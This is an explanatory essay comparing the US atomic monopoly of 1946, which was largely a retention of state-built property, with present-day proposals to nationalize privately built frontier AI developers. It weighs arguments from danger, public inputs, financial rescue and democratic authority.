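# Nationalizing a technology the state built versus one private firms built: the atomic bomb and frontier AI

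## What the 1946 law placed in state hands, and what an AI developer owns

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War through the Manhattan District, a publicly funded Army organization. In August 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly, and on 1 January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the Army's plants, laboratories and stocks. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, come from firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train them largely with private money and sell access to customers in many countries. People who want the state to take control of these firms often cite the atomic precedent, as do people who fear it will. How well the precedent applies to AI depends a good deal on who owned what in each case.

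### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The statute behind the monopoly, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), or the 1946 Act, made the AEC the owner of all "fissionable material" under US jurisdiction, including material that nobody had yet produced (Section 5). The term covered plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else that the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. The AEC could distribute some of it for research, medical therapy or licensed uses, but never enough for a bomb, and it kept title. Anyone who owned fissionable material when the law passed, or who later made some in privately financed research, lost title to it and had a right to just compensation, which in US law normally means fair market value.

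Section 4 made the AEC the exclusive owner of facilities for producing fissionable material and made private production a crime. The one exception was that a research facility could stay in private hands if it was too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An ordinary violation carried up to five years in prison, but a jury could recommend death for someone who acted with intent to injure the United States.

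The controls were looser for uranium ore, civilian uses, and research. The U.S. Congress left ore on private land with its owners, though nobody could sell or ship more than trivial amounts without a license, and the AEC could condemn ore and the land that held it. Civilian uses of atomic energy also needed a license, which the AEC could issue only after it had reported to Congress on the use and ninety days of session had passed. Research was the least restricted, and the law directed the AEC to support it in universities and firms and to supply enough material for independent work.

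Section 10 governed information and created a category called "restricted data". This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, except what the AEC decided could safely be published. Because the definition was based on subject, a private chemist's privately funded finding could fall under it as easily as one from a government laboratory. Contractors and licensees had to agree in writing to keep restricted data from any individual until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had given its approval.

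Patents caused the fiercest argument about property. James Newman had been counsel to the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, and Byron Miller had been a lawyer in the federal office that managed reconversion from war. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, describe a system that cut into private rights by degrees:

- Where an invention was useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, the law revoked any existing patent and barred new ones.
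- Where an invention had other uses as well, the patent lapsed only to the extent of its atomic use. The owner of a patent on high-vacuum pumps, which help to separate isotopes but also serve ordinary industry, kept full rights against industrial users.
- Researchers could build a copy of a patented cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles) for their own nuclear experiments. They could not build one for sale.
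- For civilian atomic uses the AEC could declare a patent "affected with the public interest". The owner then had to let the AEC and its licensees use the invention, in return for a reasonable royalty.

The law required just compensation for revoking all or part of an existing patent, and Newman and Miller expected this to be based mainly on the royalties the inventor could otherwise have earned. They thought the inventor of a bomb component lost little, since the government was the only lawful customer. The House of Representatives disagreed and passed a substitute patent section with no provision for secrecy, though it also voted for the death penalty for leaking restricted data. The Senate's version became law.

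The larger question of whether the state should own the enterprise was much less contested. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) describe the struggle over the bill as largely about civilian versus military control. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers resisting big government, championed the government monopoly. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to the project's wartime history and to growing fear of the Soviet Union.

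The law treated property differently depending on who held it. Section 13 required just compensation for whatever the state took under the sections on materials and patents. The AEC would set the sum, and an owner who found it too low would receive half at once and could sue for the rest. Section 9, which required no compensation, directed the president to transfer to the AEC the atomic property that the United States already owned, which included nearly all the property that mattered.

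### The handover of 1 January 1947

President Truman carried out section 9 by executive order, effective at midnight on 31 December 1946. The order, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reprinted in its first report to Congress, moved fissionable material, weapons, plants, technical data, patents, contracts, records and the District's civilian employees from the War Department to the AEC. If the Secretary of War wanted to keep an item and the AEC objected, the order left the decision to the president, for whom both worked.

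At the time of the transfer, the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, and the contractors that operated its installations had more than 50,000. These contractors were private firms and universities, working under an arrangement known as contractor operation, in which the government owns the plant and another organization runs it. General Electric, for instance, ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, on a reservation of nearly 400,000 acres, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The contracts were also transferred, so from New Year's Day the firms did the same work for the Atomic Energy Commission. Of the main installations that the Commission listed, only the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley was not government-owned, though the government owned some of its buildings and equipment.

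The money also stayed within the government. The president withdrew $506 million from the War Department's accounts for the project and gave $5 million to the FBI and $501 million to the AEC. The AEC immediately committed about $264 million of its share to obligations it had inherited in the transfer.

David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, wrote to the District's employees that they would keep their grade, pay and work assignments. He called their experience and loyalty the greatest asset the AEC was acquiring, according to *Lilienthal and Groves comments on CEW transfer to AEC*, a short history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. He had reason to be anxious about them. Mazuzan and Walker found that the program had already lost staff, construction and momentum because of the year and a half of waiting for a law, even though no owner was resisting. The AEC reported no interruption in operations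 on the day of the transfer.

The New Republic (1947) called the AEC, with all that it controlled, the biggest single industrial enterprise in the country, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel. Newman, who had helped draft the law, described the field as an "island of socialism in the midst of a free-enterprise economy". Idaho National Laboratory's history of the government's reactor testing site, *Proving the Principle*, still uses the phrase.

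The full state monopoly lasted eight years, until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run power reactors under license from the AEC. The state kept title to the nuclear material until another law was passed in August 1964, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

### Nationalization, retention, expropriation and taking

Writers on AI tend to use "nationalization" for everything the 1946 law did and everything a government might do to an AI firm, so this section uses four narrower terms.

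Nationalization is the transfer of a firm or industry from private to state ownership. For example, on the day of the AEC handover, Britain transferred the coal mines of several hundred private companies to a public board.

Retention means the state keeps what it has already paid for and holds title to. The Army, for example, had Hanford built with public money, and on 1 January 1947 the site passed to another part of the same government.

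Expropriation means the state takes property from private owners, with or without payment. Mexico did this to foreign oil companies in 1938 and settled the compensation years later. Britain also expropriated its coal owners, who were paid but had no choice about selling. A government that buys a firm from willing sellers nationalizes it without expropriating anyone.

In US constitutional law, the term "taking" covers government acquisition or destruction of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The 1946 Act's revocation of a privately held patent on a device for making plutonium was a taking, but the owner's other business continued as before.

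By these definitions, the 1946 monopoly was mostly retention, with some limited takings and a ban that kept firms from entering the business but did not close any existing ones. The extent of the takings is a little less certain. Newman and Miller describe the project as "financed entirely at public expense" and cite testimony that the inventors had assigned all the principal inventions to the government. But they did not simply accept the testimony, since few people had seen the secret patent files, and they remarked that the number of compensation claims would be the best evidence.

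### What a frontier AI developer consists of

The same exercise for an AI firm gives a longer list of owners.

The most valuable single item is probably the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. The developer normally holds them as a trade secret. Customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers. Those servers may belong to another company. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Some developers, including Meta and several Chinese firms, have also published the weights of certain models, so everyone who downloaded those weights has a copy.

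The firm also holds its unpublished methods as trade secrets, including its training code, its ways of selecting and cleaning data, and its records of failed experiments. It binds its employees to confidentiality, but much of this knowledge is in their heads. The methods build on a large body of open research that any competitor can read, including the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

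Nobody owns the staff, who work under employment contracts and can resign. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, where courts will not enforce most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. Many researchers are citizens of other countries, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

The firms differ most in compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run the models. Google owns data centers and designs its own AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A lease lets the developer use the machines for an agreed time and price, but they still belong to the landlord or whoever financed them. A government that acquired such a developer would get only its leases and would have to deal with a second company, which has other customers, if it wanted to own the machines.

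A developer also holds contracts with cloud suppliers, publishers that license text to it, lenders and customers, all of whom have rights under those contracts. The government was already the client in the contracts it moved from the Army to the AEC in 1947, whereas it is usually either not a party to an AI developer's contracts or one buyer among many. Customers are an asset only in the accounting sense, because most of them can switch to a rival, and a large share live outside the United States. Most of the data they put into the system remains theirs.

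Finally, the shares carry ownership of the whole company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which is publicly traded, so pension funds and small savers own part of it along with the rest of Google's business. OpenAI's owners include a nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, outside investors and employees. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic alongside its founders, staff and other investors.

A government could take an AI developer's shares or only particular assets, such as its model weights. If it took all the shares, it would acquire the whole company, including its leases, debts and obligations to foreign customers. The weights alone would be of little use without chips to run them on and people who know how to build the next model.

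## The case that a state can keep what it built but would have to seize AI

The most direct objection to using 1946 as a model for AI is that Congress was mostly dealing with its own government's property. In steps, it runs like this:

1. In 1946 the US government already held title to nearly all the atomic plants, material and inventions. It employed the workforce or had its employers under contract, it was the only customer, and it controlled the secrets.
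2. In frontier AI it has none of these four things. It is a customer, but one of many.
3. Where a government has all four, a law declaring a monopoly leaves almost everyone where they were. Where it has none, the same law takes a business from its owners.
4. So a statute worded like the 1946 Act would be mostly retention for atomic energy and mostly expropriation for AI.

The conclusion is only about what kind of act a takeover would be, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still want the government to go ahead. People who use the argument usually want to reach one of three stronger conclusions, and they often don't distinguish among them.

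One complaint is that a takeover would be wrong. It rests on a moral premise, such as that people who risk their money to make something have a claim to it that the state should respect. Legal ownership matters most here, and the complaint weakens if the state pays the owners in full.

Another argument is that a takeover would be unlawful or too expensive. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property if it pays for it, so the main issue for a properly authorized takeover is the price.

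The last claim is that nationalizing AI would fail because researchers would quit, customers would leave, or rivals elsewhere would carry on with the same knowledge. This could happen even if the shareholders had sold willingly at a good price. Evidence on one of these claims is therefore of little use in judging the others. For example, even if Washington can afford to buy an AI developer, the staff might still leave.

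### Public money in the debate of 1946

In 1946, members of Congress repeatedly brought up who had paid for the bomb, which strengthens the argument from origin. In the House debate of 17 July, printed in the Congressional Record (1946), Carl Durham of North Carolina said that about $2 billion of public funds had gone into producing the bombs, and that Congress now had to set a public policy for what came next. Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee, described the bill as moving $2.25 billion worth of property from the War and Navy Departments to the new commission.

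Public funding did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Dewey Short of Missouri also reminded the House that taxpayers had spent over $2 billion, but he was complaining that the country gave too much away to foreigners. He disliked the proposed commission too, saying it would have "the power of life and death over private industry".

Public funding mattered more in the fight over patents, where some of the property was private. The wartime government had worked to establish its own title. Captain Robert Lavender, chief patent adviser to the federal office that ran wartime research, told senators that he had arranged patent applications covering the bomb itself. He expected a rush of private applications as soon as the bomb went off, and the first to file has an advantage in a dispute. Newman and Miller, who report the testimony with some amusement, remark that anyone who built a private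 atomic bomb would infringe on the American people's property.

The 1946 Act required the AEC, when setting royalties or compensation, to consider how far federally financed research had produced the patented invention. As Newman and Miller read it, a manufacturer could still earn a fair profit for making a device that came out of a federal project, but could not also collect royalties, because it had taken no risk. The AEC could also consider what the owner had spent on development. The same rule would push up compensation for an AI developer, because private investors paid for most of the work.

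In *A Law Is Passed* (1948), Byron Miller credits Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado with defending the Senate's patent section when the two chambers met to reconcile their bills. Millikin had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate version would keep the necessary secrets and serve the public interest in "a field developed entirely at taxpayers' expense". He spoke for ninety minutes, according to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, which suggests that the senator, a former oil company president, may have wanted to hold back a competitor. The blog shows that he had a financial interest but not that it motivated him.

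Public ownership of what the public paid for was not yet settled policy. Newman and Miller describe a quiet struggle inside the government over patents from wartime research in general. The Justice Department wanted to keep control of the patents, but Newman and Miller thought its opponents were more likely to win. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), a report on a bill to create that agency, backed a middle position. Results of federally financed research would be freely available, but private parties would be protected if they had contributed substantially to a development that federal money only partly financed.

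Opponents of the atomic bill focused on its effects on private rights. Forest Harness of Indiana called the whole measure a threat to free government, but his detailed argument was about compulsory licensing, under which a patent owner must let others use an invention for a reasonable fee. He told the House that sponsors of earlier licensing bills had limited them to future patents because applying them to existing ones would take property without due process. Short then read out a statement from John W. Anderson, a spokesman for small business, that made an early version of the claim that a takeover would fail. Anderson predicted that inventors would go underground and sell to foreign agents for "black cash".

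Supporters' second argument did not depend on who had paid. President Truman made it in a letter to Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor (Truman Library, 1946). He wrote that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce fissionable material. He called the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people" but did not mention the taxpayers' $2 billion. In line with this argument, the law gave the government title even to fissionable material that a private laboratory might later make with its own money.

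The debate only partly supports the argument from origin. Danger was the main reason for wanting a monopoly over the material. Public funding helped justify the patent rules and meant that the monopoly took little from anyone outside the government. A Congress equally frightened of AI would have Truman's reason to act, but not the advantage of public funding.

### Present-day versions

Few opponents of nationalizing AI set out all three premises. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and collects the differences that critics of the comparison raise. These critics say that AI has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect, develops fast and unpredictably, and divides experts over how dangerous it is. They also point to the role of non-state actors in research and development, which is the difference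 closest to the argument from origin. Hatz defends the comparison anyway, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The argument from origin uses the comparison in that way.

Some analysts hold that AI is unlike nuclear research or any industry that a government has nationalized before, because of the amount of private money in it, the number of people who work on it and its effects throughout the economy. They expect soft nationalization instead, meaning tighter government control while ownership stays private. The private money is the strongest of these reasons. The other two are overstated, since Britain's coal industry had roughly 700,000 workers when the state took it over in 1947, and most of the economy ran on coal. The AEC also took over its vast network of plants overnight, so size alone is not the obstacle. That transfer was easy because the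 same government already owned the plants.

#### The comparison with electricity

Electricity is enormously powerful, spread quickly and became essential in war, but it never had a Manhattan Project. Private inventors and firms developed it, and most of the supply in the United States is still private, even though every tank and missile needs electricity, at least for its manufacture. Steel, explosives and computing followed a similar course, with the armed forces as one customer among many. People who predict a Manhattan Project for AI argue that the same three features bind the state to take it over, but these precedents suggest that they don't.

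One explanation is that a military can usually protect itself by keeping only the last few steps of production secret. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival that has both still can't build the bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government directly oversees so much of their supply chain. If an AI model is a general input like electricity, and becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data and tools, the government can guard the data and tools and leave the industry alone. Proponents of the comparison accept that it fails if a single system could carry out any task on command. In that case governments would fight hard to keep everyone else out.

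This makes the comparison with electricity depend on what the models can do by themselves, which has made it somewhat weaker. In 2026 Anthropic said it considered its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, whereas no power company has had to withhold electricity for fear of how customers would use it. A general-purpose model can evidently be dangerous before any army adds its own secrets.

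The comparison with electricity also understates how often governments have taken the industry into public ownership. France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946 and Britain followed in 1948, for economic and political reasons that had little to do with military secrets. In the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, bought out a large private power company in 1939, when David Lilienthal, later of the AEC, was one of its directors. The comparison shows that military importance alone need not lead to a state monopoly, but it gives no assurance that a government will leave a privately built industry in private hands.

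#### Thierer's case against state ownership

Adam Thierer makes a broader case in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders had recently argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and there were reports of early talks between Trump administration officials and developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about shares or profit-sharing. Thierer rejects both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and stakes of this kind, which he calls "soft". (His "soft" version therefore involves part-ownership or a share of profits, unlike the soft nationalization described above.)

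He has four objections. Officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, instead of leaving that choice to a market in which some of today's leading developers were unknown a few years ago. Firms would put their effort into pleasing politicians. The United States would give up the private investment and competition that made it a technological leader. And a government with influence over AI models could shape what people read and say, which worries him because he expects AI to become the most important information technology of the era.

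Thierer's strongest example is U.S. Steel. The Trump administration used its special stake in the company to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with elections to win may well treat an AI developer it owns the same way. Some of his other evidence is about regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected the airlines from competition, which is why the economist Alfred Kahn, who had led it, helped to abolish it. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Neither agency owned the companies it regulated, so these cases show that a government can protect or bully private firms without owning them. This is a problem for Thierer's argument, because he recommends broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation as the alternative to ownership.

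None of the four objections depends on who built the technology, and they would count against the AEC too. Atomic Insights makes much the same complaint about the AEC, saying that no company invested in useful atomic energy until Congress loosened the patent rules in 1954. Over the same years, the AEC supplied the armed forces with bombs and developed a reactor for submarines. This single case suggests that a state owner can meet the government's needs well and still serve everyone else badly. This matters for AI developers because most of their customers are not governments.

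### What each of the four differences requires

The difference in ownership holds if public money paid for nearly all of atomic energy and for little of AI. Government research grants helped produce the science behind both, so the contrast is not exact. Under the 1946 compensation rule, public funding counted against an owner to the extent that it had produced the invention. Partial public funding of AI would therefore narrow the difference but not remove it.

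The difference between the atomic and AI workforces is easy to overstate. In 1946, about nine in ten people on the atomic project worked for contractors and could resign. The government's agreements were with their employers. AI would be different only if AI firms refused such agreements or their researchers refused to work under them.

The government was the atomic bomb's only customer, so it could close the market to others without disappointing anyone. AI's private customers would be a lasting obstacle to nationalization only if developers depend on their revenue, much of it would disappear under state ownership, and Congress would be unwilling to replace it.

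Short told the House in 1946 that "no people, no nation has a monopoly on the discovery of truth". He thought other countries might already know as much of the science as the Americans did and lacked mainly the methods of manufacture. The government's control of the atomic secrets was valuable only while other countries lacked those methods. The contrast with AI holds only if the knowledge of how to train a frontier model has already spread too far for one government to contain. If a handful of American firms still keep the decisive methods to themselves, a state that took over the firms would acquire those methods too.

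## The case for public ownership of AI whoever built it

Truman's fear of fissionable material in private hands would have been a reason for a state monopoly even if a private company had made all of it. People who want the state to own AI can use this 1946 precedent to argue that AI's dangers justify public ownership whoever built it. Others make arguments that don't rely on the precedent. They start from the human knowledge that went into the models, the risk that the developers will run out of money, or the principle that elected governments should make decisions this large.

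### Danger

Private citizens may not own nuclear weapons, even if they could pay for every part. If an AI system could do as much harm, or give its owner as much power, the same rule would seem to apply.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also gave reasons for the government to step in. He thought a startup could not stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, and that only a government could keep other countries from building dangerous systems. He also doubted that regulation could cope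 with a crisis in which someone had to decide quickly whether to delay a training run when safety tests were ambiguous and China was reported to be making progress.

Aschenbrenner's strongest reason concerns who would command the technology. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful weapon in the world at first, and he thought a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He answered people who fear giving the state such power by pointing out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. He argued that laws, courts and norms restrain it, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, and that nobody tries to restrain it by letting companies keep their own nuclear arsenals.

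The project Aschenbrenner had in mind was less of a state enterprise than the Atomic Energy Commission. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily and might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the danger had passed. Aschenbrenner remarked that no private company may possess a finished nuclear weapon, and he called his plan "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard.

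Part of the forecast has come true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes growing calls for government involvement, including a formal recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But in his June 2026 order on advanced models, President Trump only asked developers to submit them for a 30-day review before release, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. At the end of 2026 the developers are still separate, competing companies, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

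Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company that worked with the California Institute of Technology, relied much more on the 1946 precedent. His 2023 essay for Politico, which Portside reposted as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, begins with a face-recognition system his company was training in 2014. When given a photograph of a boy with Down syndrome, the system ranked the boy's father as the third-closest match among 14,000 faces. Jennings could see no resemblance, and the engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain the match. Jennings concluded that laws requiring AI to be transparent would achieve little. He wrote that leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He also rejected a pause, which he thought would mainly benefit China, and ordinary regulation, which he thought too slow.

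That left what Jennings called the Truman option. The president would take control of the most advanced models, the "nuclear reactors" of AI, and put them under a Humane AI Commission. *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (Hartley, 2024) explains the appeal of using the Atomic Energy Commission as a model, since it put ownership and authority in a part of government "relatively insulated from day-to-day politics". Jennings also claimed that Franklin Roosevelt had temporarily nationalized parts of General Motors and the Kaiser shipyards during the war. This exaggerates the government's role, since it mostly gave those firms contracts and paid for new plants.

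Jennings, the writer who took Truman's monopoly most directly as his model, is no less worried about AI than he was, but he no longer thinks the government must own it to deal with the danger. In June 2026 he told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that he wanted experts to review the most powerful models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, while companies kept ownership. In 2023 he had dismissed that kind of approval because it would burden small companies.

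The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest in the other direction. His column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some of his evidence comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon had quit the company, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, and three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct the supply of goods for national defense.

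Ackerman weakens his case by wondering whether the developers are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. If the frightening forecasts are marketing, the government has no weapon to seize. Even if the technology is dangerous, that does not determine what its owners should be paid. The 1946 Act, which promised compensation to private owners of fissionable material, supports Ackerman's position on taking control but contradicts his position on payment.

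The best reply to the argument from danger is that the state would be a more dangerous owner than a private firm. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned of a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and watch Americans on a mass scale. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, quotes him as saying there is no point in beating China if the United States ends up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

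The AEC's history partly supports this reply. In a 2023 article for The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, says that the AEC tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and that its hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini Atoll made nearby islands uninhabitable. Much of the article is a general attack on government research, and one of its examples, the internet, weakens that attack because it grew out of a network that the Pentagon built. The bomb tests are more relevant because the AEC both made the weapons and judged whether it was safe to test them, with no independent regulator to stop it.

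Aschenbrenner answers that institutions already restrain a government that has enormous power. This is reasonable but incomplete, because courts and legislators can only restrain what they know about. He acknowledged that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project.

The comparison with 1946 also has a practical problem, because a frontier model's dangerous and everyday abilities come from the same weights. Congress could take enriched uranium, a distinct substance, and leave ordinary industry mostly alone. A government that took a model's weights to keep them from weapon makers would also take over a service that millions of people use to write code and email.

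### Public inputs

Senator Bernie Sanders thinks it matters who built AI, and he says everybody did. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times in June 2026, he writes that the models are built on "our collective intelligence": books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and conversations going back generations. The companies mostly used this material without permission or payment. He argues that the public should share in the wealth because a public resource is producing it.

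He proposed a one-time tax of 50%, which companies would pay in stock. A summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out the terms:

- The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would fall due 90 days after the law passed, or 90 days after a company first qualified.
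- A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public owned a share of the AI business only.
- The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public.
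- Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its market value for direct payments and other public purposes. The summary puts the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations, enough to pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000 a year.
- The fund's money could not be used to bail out AI companies.

Under the plan in the op-ed, the government would also get equal representation on each company's board. The bill would extend well beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to companies that own data centers but have never trained a model.

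Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Sanders says that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the idea, but in the passages he quotes, the companies only propose public funds with a stake in AI and don't mention giving up half their stock.

Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. Besides objecting on constitutional grounds, he argues that the appeal to collective knowledge would justify confiscating almost anything. Houses, cars and refrigerators all rest on knowledge that other people accumulated, as do his own writings on democracy, which draw on ideas from ancient Greece. He says AI developers built on existing knowledge, as everyone does, and added something important.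 If they used copyrighted work illegally, he argues, the authors should sue for damages, because taking the stock would only transfer the illegal profit from the companies to the government.

Sanders could answer that a refrigerator maker benefits from old discoveries, while an AI developer copies books into its training data. This is a better argument than the one about humanity's knowledge, but it gives a claim to the people who wrote the books, many of whom are not American and would get nothing from the fund. It also gives no reason to take 50% of the stock rather than 5%. Somin's reply is weaker against an ordinary tax on profits, which companies in every industry pay regardless of who invented their products.

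The comparison with Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, has a similar weakness. Norway declared the oil under its seabed state property before companies began pumping it, and Alaska's fund likewise draws on oil from land the state owned. Both governments were charging for something they had kept, which is much closer to retention than to expropriation, whereas a tax of half the stock would amount to expropriation.

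Sanders does not rely on the atomic precedent, and it would not help him much. Under the 1946 compensation rule, officials could trace federal money to a particular invention. Nobody could similarly divide a model's value among the people who wrote the billions of texts it was trained on. The bomb also drew on collective knowledge, including physics from Berlin, Rome and Cambridge, but Congress did not give Germany, Italy or Britain a share of the Atomic Energy Commission.

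The bill would also give the government a conflict of interest. Its commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and the annual payments would grow with the companies. Yet Sanders seems to want to stop some of that growth. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. If investors value the companies partly for the superintelligence they hope to build, a ban would reduce the fund's value. According to the ownership bill's summary, the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to count on $1,000 a year would receive less.

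### Rescue

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should wait, and take over the two companies if investors lose faith and they collapse. They doubt that the companies will ever be profitable. A frontier model is expensive to train and depreciates within months, when a newer one appears, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under the proposal, the companies would become government agencies. The research side would resemble the national laboratories, and computing would be run like a water or power utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules about what it could charge.

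Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect public agencies to be more open, to train only on properly licensed data and to carry no advertising. They also expect the agencies to save energy by ending the contest between companies to train ever larger models. Executives and investors would get no large payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay or go elsewhere.

This plan mostly avoids the objection to seizing what others built, since shareholders in a failed company have little left to lose and may be glad to sell. The plan makes sense even if AI is not a weapon, as long as people would miss the products. The 1946 handover is a poor precedent because the atomic program had no investors and was in no danger of bankruptcy. A closer one is Conrail, the railroad Congress created in the 1970s from the remains of bankrupt ones. The government sold it in 1987, once it was making money.

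Schneier and Nathan Sanders's condition for nationalizing Anthropic, that the markets reject it, has so far not been met. In November 2026, three months after their article appeared, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors paid more than the company had first asked.

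That condition could still be met later. Ortutay reported that as Anthropic went public, it was unprofitable under standard accounting rules, owed $6.2 billion and had signed deals that required it to spend about $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Lichtenberg wrote in June that its internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that a crash would take down the whole world economy, leaving the government to deal with the consequences anyway.

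Even then, a rescue by the state might not be worthwhile. If free models are only months behind, the public would lose little when a developer failed, and Congress could pay universities to improve the free ones. A rescue would preserve the developer's lead, but that lead depends on researchers whom Schneier and Nathan Sanders would invite to leave if they disliked the pay. A bankrupt developer would probably also attract private buyers, such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which could keep its service running without public money. And a government that bought the whole company would inherit its computing contracts, which may well have caused the bankruptcy. The case for a public purchase would be strongest if no private buyer came forward, or if the likely buyer was already so dominant that the government wanted to prevent the sale.

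### Democratic authority

On 28 February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on X about the company's new contract to supply AI for the US military's classified networks. Hours before the deal, the Trump administration had said it was labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to sign a contract unless it explicitly prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose targets without human oversight.

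Many of the questions Altman received touched on nationalization. He replied that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also thought a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important.

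This was a passing remark, and Altman was not neutral. According to Ma, he had pitched Trump on a government stake in AI companies in early 2025. But in other answers he expressed surprise that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and the voters, and he said he was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". These answers suggest an argument that what a very capable AI may be used for is a public decision, which a few executives should not make even if they would make it well. That argument does not depend on whether AI resembles a bomb or on who paid for it.

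In the same session, someone asked whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to give the military access to an AGI. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy." Bernie Sanders objects to this kind of private control, and the board seats and voting shares in his plan are meant to end it.

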